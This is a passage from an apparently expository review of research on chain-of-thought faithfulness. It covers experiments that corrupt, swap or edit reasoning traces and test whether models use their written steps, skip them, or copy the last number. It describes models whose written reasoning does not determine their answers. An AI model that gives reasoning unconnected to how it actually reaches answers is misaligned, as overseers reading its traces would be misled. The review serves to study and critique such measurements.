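Pure chaining can't explain the 83% on three-step problems, where it would score about 4%. The model must have learned something better for short problems. On the longest problems, the model's 3% to 5% is consistent with chaining, but also with random guessing among 23 numbers. The patching results are better evidence for chaining. In a larger, pretrained GPT-2, only the numbers and the output position affected the answer when the problem subtracted no variable. When it did subtract one, the variable's token also affected the answer. Counting how often a wrong answer equals the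 chained sum would be a more direct test.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to a basic flaw in how the models reason, because more data and pretraining reduced it without removing it. With 50,000 problem templates per length, a pretrained GPT-2 got 89% of five-step problems right when three of the four variables were subtracted, and 25% when all four were. Using ten times as many five-step templates raised these figures to 92% and 47%. But only one five-step problem in 256 subtracts all four variables, so the model may instead just learn rare cases last.

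The problem also appeared in large models from 2024 when they had to answer without a trace. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables but only about 30% of those with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

This sign error is closely related to the sign-token failure but is not an instance of it, because the model writes no trace that it could ignore. A trace would help with this error if the model used it, because after writing "*m* = 11" the model would only have to work out 11 − 11.

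### Noise in the prompt and noise in the step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when a model uses its written step. They trained small three-layer transformers on two million sequences such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

with arithmetic modulo 97. The first expression is the prompt, the second is a one-step trace, and the last number is the answer. A model can get 96 by working out 18 − 19, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning. It can also go back to the prompt and work out 2 × 9 − 19, which they call skip-step reasoning and which bypasses the trace.

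They added two kinds of noise to the training data. With a probability called the prompt noise, they replaced one of the two factors in the prompt (the 2 or the 9) with a random number. With another probability, the step noise, they replaced the 18 in the written step. They always kept the original problem's final answer. Step noise works like an invariance objective because it rewards the correct answer after a broken step.

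They define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency definition, a model is faithful if both its written step and its answer are correct for every prompt. But a model could write a correct step and still calculate the answer from the prompt. The stricter definition also requires the answer to follow from whatever step is written. To test this, they replace the first number in the model's step with a random one. A perfectly stepwise model answers from the new expression, while a perfectly skip-step model doesn't change its answer. They report how often the answer stays the same (the non-flip rate) and the average KL divergence between the answers before and after the replacement, which is the same kind of divergence that CSR rewards.

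Without noise, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the model learned the stepwise rule, and its non-flip rate was zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since evaluating the step takes one operation and evaluating the prompt takes two. They tested this by putting the step before the prompt, and the model still relied on the simpler expression. When they made the prompt harder to evaluate, the model tolerated more noise in the step before it stopped using it.

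With noise, the model does better to trust whichever expression is more reliable. Suppose the prompt noise is 1% and the step noise is 10%. The stepwise rule is then right about 90% of the time and the skip-step rule about 99%. The two rules only differ when the prompt and the step disagree, and the noise levels determine which is probably right in those cases (ignoring rare coincidences):

| Prompt noise | Step noise | Prompt right when they disagree | Step right when they disagree | What the model had learned by the end of training |
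|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8% | Skip the step |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% | Spread its probability over all the numbers |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 91% | Use the step |

For each level of prompt noise, Wang and colleagues found a threshold for step noise. Both measures of unfaithfulness stay close to zero until step noise passes that threshold, then rise sharply. The preference for the simpler rule seems to keep the model using the step even when it is slightly less reliable than the prompt.

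The rule can also change during training. With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the model first learned to use the step, reaching 90% accuracy, and later learned to skip it, reaching 99%. In between, it answered confidently when the prompt and the step agreed but gave nearly equal probability to all 97 numbers when they disagreed. With 10% noise in both the prompt and the step, the model was still in this intermediate phase when training ended. The best response to a disagreement would have been to give about 47% to each of the two candidate answers.

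In the mixed phase, a network learns to detect a mismatch and abandon its answer without following the changed step. This matters for training on edited traces because the sensitivity objective in CSR would reward that behavior. If the model is almost certain of its answer on a clean trace and spreads its probability evenly on an edited one, the divergence is about ln 97, or 4.6 nats. Counting changed answers would probably make this model look as dependent on its trace as one that recalculates. The size of the divergence can separate them here, since the stepwise model trained without noise confidently gave a different answer and averaged 24.7 nats. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's output directly with the answers that stepwise reasoning would give, which is a better check than either the count or the divergence.

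They conclude that long fine-tuning on written reasoning may make models less faithful, but their experiments support this only where the steps are less reliable than the prompts. Real training data may well be like that, because developers often keep a model-written trace if its final answer is correct, even though some of its steps may be bad. Arcuschin and colleagues found illogical jumps in such traces. On the other hand, real problems are often much harder to solve directly from the question than from a nearly finished trace, and in these experiments a larger gap in difficulty made models more likely to rely on the step. The outcome also depended partly on the random seed, which affected when the phases began and, for some models, which phase they ended in.

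### Multipliers that give the answer away

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a cue in the prompt makes a model more likely to skip its step. They changed the modulus to 38 and the format to

$$(a - b) \times c \;\rightarrow\; d \times c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

where the first operator can also be a plus. They treat *c* = 0, *c* = 2 and *c* = 19 as shortcut values, on the grounds that the answer is then very likely to be 0 whatever the intermediate result *d* is.

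This is true of only some of the values. If *c* is 0, the answer is always 0. If *c* is 19, the answer is 0 when *d* is even and 19 when *d* is odd, so it is 0 half the time. If *c* is 2, the answer is 0 only when *d* is 0 or 19, which is about 5% of the 38 possible values. The rate is the same for every other nonzero even *c*. Averaged over the three shortcut values, the answer is 0 about 52% of the time, compared with 7.7% over all values of *c*.

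Wang and colleagues compared the faithfulness measures on prompts with these three values and on the full test set. The measures indicated less use of the step on the shortcut prompts, which they interpret as the model relying on the cue. (One sentence in the paper has the non-flip rate lower on these prompts, but this seems to be a slip, since the figure's caption and the other measures point the other way.)

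This comparison can show a gap even without a shortcut, because *c* also appears in the written step. Suppose a model always calculates *d* × *c* from the step, and an experimenter replaces *d* with a random number. If *c* is 0, the answer is still 0. If *c* is 19, the answer stays the same whenever the old and new *d* are both even or both odd, which happens half the time. If *c* is 2, it stays the same one time in 19. The model would therefore keep its answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut prompts and 7.7% of the time on the full set, a gap of 44 percentage points.

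The model may still have used the cue. With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, skipping the step is advantageous anyway, and *c* = 0 makes skipping especially easy. But showing that the model used the cue would require a higher non-flip rate than a stepwise model would produce on the same prompts. A cleaner test would use only replacements that change the value of *d* × *c*. The same caution applies to edited traces in general, because some edits leave the correct answer unchanged, and a model that doesn't react to them isn't making an error.

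### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) replaced entire traces with traces for other problems, a much larger change than step noise, which corrupts one number in a short trace. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest sum of distance traveled so far and estimated distance remaining. Each trace lists the cells the algorithm considers, with their coordinates and these two distances. A program can replay the trace to check that every operation is legal and that the search leads to the path the model gives.

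One model trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct traces and paths. Another trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the trace for a different one. A third saw only mazes and paths. Valmeekam and colleagues then tested all three on new mazes of the same type and on cave-like mazes with loops, which the training data didn't include:

| Training data | Correct paths, same type of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
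|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

In a second experiment, they trained on mazes that could contain loops, and the model trained on swapped traces did even better. It found a correct path in 89.1% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

A model can get most of the benefit of writing a trace without training on correct ones. A swapped trace gives no information about the path that follows it, so training favors finding the path from the maze itself and ignoring the trace's content. The experimenters built this bypass into the data, and the high accuracy is good evidence that the model learned it.

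If the content of the trace is useless, it is harder to explain why writing one raises accuracy to 83%, from 10% for the model trained on paths alone. The trace may give the network more computation, since it processes the maze again with each new token. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, which also add tokens, but their model hadn't trained on dots. Or the traces may be useful as training material, because even a trace from the wrong maze shows which cells are neighbors and how costs add up. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

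*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a calculation from one run of the network to the next, and that this state need not match what the tokens mean in English. A trace that looks irrelevant could then still hold information the model needs. This explanation doesn't fit the original swapped training very well, because the model learned to imitate traces unrelated to the maze it was given. That training did nothing to encourage the model to encode information about the maze in its tokens.

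It is more plausible that a model stores information in its trace tokens after reinforcement learning, which lets it change its traces in any way that improves its answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained both models further with reinforcement learning. The swapped-trace model's score on its own type of maze rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, though it still produced no valid traces, while the correct-trace model's score rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. One could test whether the swapped-trace model had started to store information in its tokens by replacing its trace with one it wrote for another maze and checking whether the path changes.

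The model trained on correct traces may well use them. On familiar mazes, nearly all its correct paths came with a valid trace that led to the same path. This is what one would expect if the model followed the trace, but it doesn't prove that it did. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a similar model trained on 50,000 mazes found only 16.2% of the paths, and 51.8% of those had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take such results as evidence that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected. But a single illegal operation in thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, so some of the invalid traces may still have led the model to the right path.

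They also swapped only some of the traces. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy first fell and then rose again, until it matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. The competition that Wang and colleagues observed would produce a similar curve. While most traces are correct, the model learns to rely on them and loses accuracy when one is irrelevant. Once most are irrelevant, it learns to find the path without them.

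### Wrong digits and misplaced steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, spoiled traces for a much more capable model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, on 4,618 long solutions to math problems that another model had written. They then repeated the training with different kinds of damage and averaged the accuracy over four math benchmarks:

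| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

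Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its individual steps. However, training on traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 63.1%, which is about a quarter of the roughly 12 points gained from correct traces. Randomizing 70% of the digits removed just over a third of that gain. (The gain is measured from 54.2%, the average of the four scores in the paper's table for the model without fine-tuning. The table prints this average as 56.7%.) Some of the smaller differences may be noise. For example, randomizing 50% of the digits lowered the score on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, by 3.3 points, which is one of its 30 questions.

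A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be mostly correct. A long solution can contain several pages of sensible algebra, checking and backtracking, with one mistake near the end.

The result for random digits is more surprising but has a fairly simple explanation. When the experimenters randomize 70% of the digits, each digit has a 30% chance of staying the same, and a random replacement matches the original one time in ten. The right digit therefore appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would still assign the highest probability to the right digit. It could train on traces full of wrong digits and still write fairly accurate ones, especially since it could already do arithmetic. When every digit is random, the right digit is no more likely than any other, and accuracy collapses.

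Even that collapse doesn't show how much the answer depends on the steps. An average of 2.7% suggests that the final answers in the training data also had random digits. If so, the model may have learned to answer with random numbers.

The experiment therefore shows that some errors in training traces do little harm, but not that the model ignores the traces' content. The result with misplaced steps suggests that content matters a good deal. Each of those steps was coherent and came from a correct solution, and the traces stayed about as long as before, but the model did worse after training on them than it had without any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues describe this as damage to structure, but it is also damage to content, because a step about counting combinations has no useful information for a geometry problem.

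Irrelevant traces were far better than none in the mazes, but worse than none for Li and colleagues' model (44.5% compared with 49.5%). This may be because the maze models had up to 500,000 examples from which to learn to find a path directly from the maze. A few thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model to solve competition problems without working through them, so when Li and colleagues' model learned to write irrelevant steps, it had no equally good way to reach the answer. Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters on their mazes and got largely similar results.

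## Corrupted-trace tests and the number before the answer

If an edit to the trace leaves a model's answer unchanged, researchers may conclude that the model ignored the trace. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tests eleven frontier models this way, corrupting one step of the trace with wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, swapped facts or a deletion. Saffarini finds that the trace did not determine the answer in about a fifth of trials. In these trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request.

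But the model may instead have copied a result that the edit left in place, such as the 12 in Jessie's "20 + 8 = 12". Such a model does use the trace, but only one number in it. Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS) is the share of correctly answered questions on which an edit changes the answer. It would be zero for this model, just as it would for a model that ignores the trace.

### Copying the last number

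In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how small models get from a finished trace to an answer. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the first 500 problems in the GSM8K test set. Liu placed a finished trace at the start of the model's reply, added the four hash signs that mark the final answer in GSM8K, and let the model write only what comes next. With this design, called prefix completion, the model cannot reason further in writing. Because the trace is supplied, the design does not show how the model would have produced it.

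Liu kept the problems that each model had solved and corrupted different numbers in the traces:

| Numbers in the trace | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrupted | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| All corrupted except the correct answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All intact | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Keeping the correct answer in an otherwise corrupted trace raised accuracy by 92.1 points for Qwen, 87.5 for Llama and 54.3 for Gemma. These gains are 88% to 92% of each model's accuracy with an intact trace. (Liu's abstract gives the range as 89% to 92%, but the figure for Llama is 87.9%.) Also keeping all the other numbers added at most 2.4 points. Gemma scored only 60.4% on intact traces because the inserted format interacts badly with its chat template.

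Qwen and Llama already scored 99% or more, so the other steps could barely raise their scores. Liu therefore repeated the test with a weaker version of Qwen without instruction training. It scored 73.5% when only the correct answer was intact. Leaving the other steps intact as well raised this by just 2 points, which could easily be noise.

These results show that the models need the correct number in the trace, but they don't show how the models find it. In another test, Liu left the correct answer in place and added a wrong one after it, just before the hash signs. Qwen gave the wrong number 95% of the time when that number was one away from the correct answer and 88% when it was a random number of the same length. Llama's figures were 95% and 87%. Gemma gave the wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time on the 196 problems where it handled the format.

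The wording around the number mattered as well as its position. When the added text presented the number as the answer, Qwen copied it 89% of the time and Llama 88%. With the number alone, the rates fell to 45% and 26%, and after "Note:" they were 21% and 34%. The steps above a line like "the answer is 13" supported a different answer, which the models rarely gave, although one could argue that writing 13 is sensible after reading that line.

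Liu also checked whether the models could have used those steps. Here are the results for problems that the models had originally solved:

| Trace before the answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

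When the final number was wrong, correct steps were hardly better than steps full of wrong numbers. When Liu removed the final number, Qwen got 40% right from the same steps. So it could finish some of the calculations, but having a number to copy stopped it from doing so. The calculations were mostly easy, since about three quarters of the problems that the models recovered can be solved with a single operation on the last visible result.

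Gemma copied the wrong final number 57% of the time in this experiment, compared with 12% to 19% in the earlier one. This is probably because Liu had now replaced every occurrence of the correct answer, so Gemma could no longer copy it instead. If so, Gemma also relies on finding the answer in the text, but is more selective about which number it copies.

When they wrote freely, all three models also gave the last number in the trace as their answer 96% to 97% of the time, and 91% to 96% of the time on problems they got wrong. Liu takes this as another sign of copying, since a model that computed its answer should sometimes give a wrong answer that differs from the last number. That argument is weak, and the edited traces are much better evidence, because a model that makes an early mistake, carries it forward and reports the result will also give an answer that matches its last number.

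Copying can also explain why shuffling the steps of an arithmetic trace often has little effect. In Liu's tests, shuffling the steps preserved 68% to 87% of the benefit of having a trace. When Liu kept the answer step last and shuffled everything else, Qwen recovered 99% of the lost accuracy and Llama 93%. On logic puzzles with lettered options, which have no final number to copy, shuffling preserved only 44% of the benefit for Qwen and 21% for Llama. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, shuffled all the words of a trace and still found much higher accuracy than with no trace. They attribute this to the words themselves, which seem to activate relevant knowledge.

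Larger models copied the added wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32%, although both still needed the correct answer somewhere in the trace. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces copied the wrong number 71% of the time. This was less than Qwen and Llama models of a similar size, but training on long traces had not eliminated the copying.

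### The answer line in benchmark solutions

The solutions in GSM8K usually end by stating the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examines how this affects a common experiment in which researchers corrupt different parts of a trace to find out which steps matter.

Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping operators, exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus", and raising numbers by one. The model then read the solution and gave an answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results with and without the answer line were very different:

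| Solution | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without the answer line | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.760. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model does its important reasoning at the end. But the corruption also changes a line such as "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25", and a model that copies the 25 gets the problem wrong. Once Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 0.040. (Garcia describes this as a comparison on 300 matched problems, but the printed accuracies behind the 0.760 come from 100.)

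Without the answer line, the model scored at least 89.7% whichever third of the trace Garcia corrupted, compared with 6% from the question alone. It must therefore have used something in the two uncorrupted thirds. This is easy to miss in the standard test, where the answer line makes the first two thirds look useless.

The same risk applies to earlier claims about which steps matter. A study may find that the last steps matter most, or that damage to early steps does little harm, because the answer appears near the end. Garcia got the opposite pattern on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions never restate the answer. Phi-3-mini, another small model, scored 80% with intact solutions, 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third, and 70% when Garcia corrupted the last third. These problems also differ from GSM8K in other ways, so comparing versions with and without the answer line better isolates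 that line's effect.

Removing the answer line can itself change a model's answers. In some runs, Garcia replaced the answer with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", and Phi-3-mini reversed the sign of its answer on 58 of 100 problems and Qwen2.5-7B on 94. A more neutral sentence avoided the reversals, but removing the answer line still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27%, before any corruption. On the 76 problems it solved in both formats, corrupting the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the answer line and by 10.5 without it.

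Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately:

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B: correct | Qwen2.5-3B: gave the wrong line's number | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: gave the wrong line's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | – | 98.7% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 4.7% | 92.0% |

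Garcia stresses that the quality of the steps makes a difference of only 1 to 5 points. This is true when the answer line is correct. When it is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger one. The models do consult the steps, and a test that always ends with the correct answer can't detect it. (Some of these correct answers may still be copies, taken from the last calculation instead of the answer line.)

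How often a model follows a wrong answer line depends on the model and on the wording. Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time in one format and 100% when the closing statement was more forceful. In the milder format, the rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-14B, a newer model, followed the wrong line 48% of the time, so size isn't the only factor. For Qwen2.5-7B, Liu's 9.5% is much lower than either of Garcia's figures, perhaps because the two studies present the trace and the wrong answer differently.

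The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading before the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

A small model can copy its answer from the last line of its trace and still have used the trace to work that answer out. Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer. It got 1.5% of problems right before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the whole trace. The model seems to build up the result as it writes. By the end of the trace, the result is usually on the last line, so copying it works. Copying causes errors only when the last line is wrong and the steps above it are right, which is the case in many corruption tests.

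Garcia recommends that any such study compare accuracy with and without the trace, report where the answer appears, and corrupt every part of the trace in turn.

### Changed digits in larger reasoning models

Reasoning models have more opportunity to catch a wrong number, because they can check the trace before answering. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested whether five of them do: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao. They started with traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had solved a problem. They changed one or more digits in the results at the end of a calculation but left the steps unchanged. They then gave each model the problem and the edited trace, which they presented as the model's own previous thinking.

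In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. Cui and colleagues changed one digit of the product, making it 159,973,389,714,262. The model worked through the problem again with correct steps but ended with the altered product.

They scored each answer with a "compromising rate". If $D_T$ is the number of digits they changed and $D_{CPT}$ is the number of changed digits that reappear in the answer, the rate is

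$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_{CPT}}$$

A model that adopts none of the changed digits scores 0.5, and one that adopts all of them scores 1. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00. o3-mini scored 0.50, and o1 scored 0.67, which means it adopted the changed digit about a third of the time. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao still scored 1.00 when the prompt said that the trace contained errors and told them to ignore it. DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 0.83 with that warning, and to 0.50 when the researchers also supplied the opening words of its reply.

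These numbers are rough because there were only six word problems, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The test also differs from Liu's because the edited trace was part of the prompt. Accepting a 15-digit product presented as the model's own earlier work is a different mistake from being unable to ignore the last number. The models resisted the errors better when Cui and colleagues changed more digits. They suggest that resistance depends on how far the result is from the correct one, which would fit a model that roughly checks the number and accepts it if it is close enough.

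Cui and colleagues present their findings as partly contradicting Li and colleagues, who found that wrong digits in training traces do less harm than disordered steps, but the two results are compatible. Li and colleagues changed the training traces, and a model can learn a good way of working from examples with some wrong numbers. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the change was to what a trained model read just before it answered, and there the model can copy a wrong number straight into its answer.

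### A peak near the end of the trace

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a step's influence on the answer peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then falls. They suggest that one could cut the remaining steps with little loss. Liu and Garcia found that the end of an arithmetic trace has a very large influence, so Ye and colleagues may have measured the same effect in a different form.

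They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: DeepSeek-Coder, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. To measure the influence of a step, they introduced an error into it, deleted every later step and asked for the answer. Their measure starts from the margin by which the model favors the correct answer over the best wrong one, which they scale so that different models are comparable. If LD is this margin, the influence of the step is

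$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A value of 100 means the correct answer has lost its whole lead. On GSM8K, the average was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder, 97 for Llama and 61 for Gemma.

The example errors for GSM8K change a result, such as "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". The test also deletes the later steps, so the wrong number is the last one the model sees. A model that copies the last number would answer 32 regardless of the earlier steps. Copying could therefore account for much of the high average on GSM8K.

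Copying explains the peak less well. A model that only copies the last number would answer wrongly wherever the trace is cut, because the correct answer is gone and a wrong number is now last. Its influence curve should be roughly flat and high, without a fall near the end.

But Ye and colleagues compared only the first token of numerical answers, which could produce such a fall. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so 30 and 32 both begin with the token "3". If the last step should give the answer as 30 but gives 32, and the model copies 32, the first token is still correct and the measure shows no damage. At earlier steps, the wrong number is usually some other quantity with a different first digit, so copying it does affect the measure. A model that copies would then seem to depend heavily on every step except the last. This possible explanation would have to be checked for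 each model, because it doesn't work if the tokenizer treats 30 and 32 as whole tokens.

Number copying can't explain why influence also peaked late on the other two tasks, which were logic problems with true-or-false answers and a task that asks for the next closing bracket. The deletions are a more likely cause here. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect at one step may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient, and this becomes more likely towards the end of a trace.

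The peak's position also varies more widely than 70% to 85%. On the logic problems, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps where influence could fall. On GSM8K, it came at step 5 or 6, but the paper gives the length of those traces as six steps in one place and eight in another.

A simple, useful control would be to cut the trace at the same place but leave the last remaining step correct. If the model copies the last number, the error should reduce accuracy relative to this control only in a step that states the final answer, because the number in any other step is the wrong answer even when the step is correct. If the model finishes the calculation, the error should reduce accuracy in every step that feeds into the result.

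### Edits that separate copying from recomputing

Suppose a trace ends with "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs", and 30 is the correct answer. An experimenter could edit the line in several ways, and each edit distinguishes different kinds of models:

| Last line after the edit | Model that answers from the question | Model that copies the result | Model that recomputes the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 2 = 30 | 30 | 30 | 17 |
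| 15 × 2 = 32 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 15 + 2 = 17 | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| 15 + 2 = | 30 | nothing to copy | 17 |
| 15 + 2 = 32 | 30 | 32 | 17 |

A model that corrects the error also answers 30 in every row, so none of these edits can distinguish it from a model that ignores the trace.

If a test swaps only the operator, as Akter and colleagues did in their worked example, a model that copies the result from the trace appears to ignore the trace. Liu, Garcia and Cui and colleagues all changed only the result, which makes a model that recomputes it appear to ignore the trace too. These edits detect copying well, but when the model answers 30, they don't show how it got that number.

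Carrying the edit through to the result shows whether the trace influences the answer at all, but it can't distinguish copying from recomputing, because both then give the same number. Lanham and colleagues came close to this design when they inserted a mistake and let the model write the rest of the trace. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to choose the most trustworthy of several traces. It keeps the opening of a trace and has a language model write a new continuation that contains an error, such as a wrong operation. In one example, the sine of an angle is 0.7, the opposite side is 7 and the task is to find the third side. The original trace finds a hypotenuse of 10 and then a third side of √51. The altered one divides by the wrong side and ends with 10. Because the error carries through to the result, the altered trace doesn't contain the correct answer for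 a model to copy.

However, Sun and colleagues measure which continuation the model prefers, not whether its answer changes. The trace scores well if the model usually prefers the original continuation to the altered one. They multiply this score by a second one for how confidently the model judges that the trace leads to the correct answer. They argue that the model can't rely on style, because both continuations come from a language model and follow the same opening. But in their example the altered continuation is shorter, since it skips the Pythagorean theorem. A model could prefer the original for that reason, or because it already knows the answer. The method may well be useful for choosing traces, but it doesn't test whether a model uses its own trace to answer.

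Liu and Garcia removed the result from the trace, which leaves the model to either finish the calculation or answer from the question. The experimenter can tell these apart by comparing accuracy with a no-trace baseline, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference was 29 points. On any single problem, however, a correct answer can come from either route unless the operator has also been changed.

The edit in the last row of the table separates all three models, because the result it leaves is neither the original answer nor the one that follows from the line. Garcia's condition with corrupted steps and a wrong answer line comes closest to it. Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer 2% of the time, the number in the answer line 95% of the time, and some other number the remaining 3%. Qwen3-8B also gave some other number only about 3% of the time. So even if the corrupted steps led to a definite third answer,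 these models almost never gave it.

That last step in the argument depends on comparing the new answer with the one the edited trace implies, which Garcia didn't do. Wang and colleagues did this with small transformers, using one-line traces in which replacing one number always implies exactly one new answer. This is harder with word problems, because after several operators are swapped and several numbers raised at random, later lines may no longer follow from earlier ones, and the trace may not imply any particular answer. The experimenter has to make one planned change and work out its consequences before testing the model.

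## How reasoning models treat a damaged trace: ignoring, repairing or following it

Liu's small models had to answer immediately after an edited trace. A reasoning model usually keeps writing after an edit, so it has a chance to notice the damage and undo it. Reinforcement learning may also encourage this, because a model that makes a mistake gets the reward only if its final answer is still right. This works like an invariance objective applied to the model's own mistakes, so it doesn't favor repairing a bad step over ignoring it.

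### Random "not"s in the trace

The closest test of a discounted sign token comes from Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025). Their paper, *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, mainly examines why training on people's preferences between answers may fail to teach reasoning. As part of their argument, they inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens while two models were writing, wherever in a sentence that fell. In a second version they inserted "MEOW" instead, and in a third they deleted five characters from the recent text.

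One model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model. The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on traces from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The 25 questions were ten math problems and fifteen logic and spatial puzzles.

| Change every 100 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 56% |
| Insert "not" | 28% | 56% |
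| Insert "MEOW" | 28% | 44% |
| Delete five characters | 24% | 48% |

The extra "not"s didn't lower the reasoning model's score, but they lowered the ordinary model's by 12 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models have learned robust strategies. Their main example is backtracking, where a model returns to an earlier step to check or redo it. When they examined R1's undisturbed traces on ten questions, they found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected no error. They think training makes a model check often because it can't easily identify when a check is necessary.

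These accuracies are less certain than they look. All of them are multiples of 4 points, as they would be if each model answered 25 questions once. That would give a standard error of about 10 points, but the paper reports about 4, which would fit roughly 150 answers. If each model did answer each question once, the ordinary model's loss from "not" is only three questions, and so is the reasoning model's loss from "MEOW". The two models may also differ in more than their reasoning training. Zhao and colleagues describe the reasoning model as built on the ordinary one, but DeepSeek appears to have started from a math-specialized relative.

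Even if the zero loss is real, the model may not have rechecked anything. More likely, it ignores a "not" that doesn't fit its sentence. Many of the insertions probably produced something like "the total not is 12", and a model can ignore that "not" without redoing the sum. Ignoring every "not" would also protect the model from the extra ones, but it would then misread the genuine ones. Some of the puzzles depend on who is lying and who is not, so this rule would probably have lowered its score on undisturbed questions.

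The ordinary model's performance fell as much with "MEOW", which can't reverse a statement, as with "not". So the interruptions themselves may have caused the drop, in which case the experiment mostly compares how much interruptions affect the two models.

Repetition could also protect a reasoning model, because a long trace often states the same result several times. A stray "not" in one place does little harm if the model can read the result elsewhere. Separating these explanations would require reading what the model wrote after each harmful "not", but Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy for the disturbed runs.

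### Three responses to a wrong number of apples

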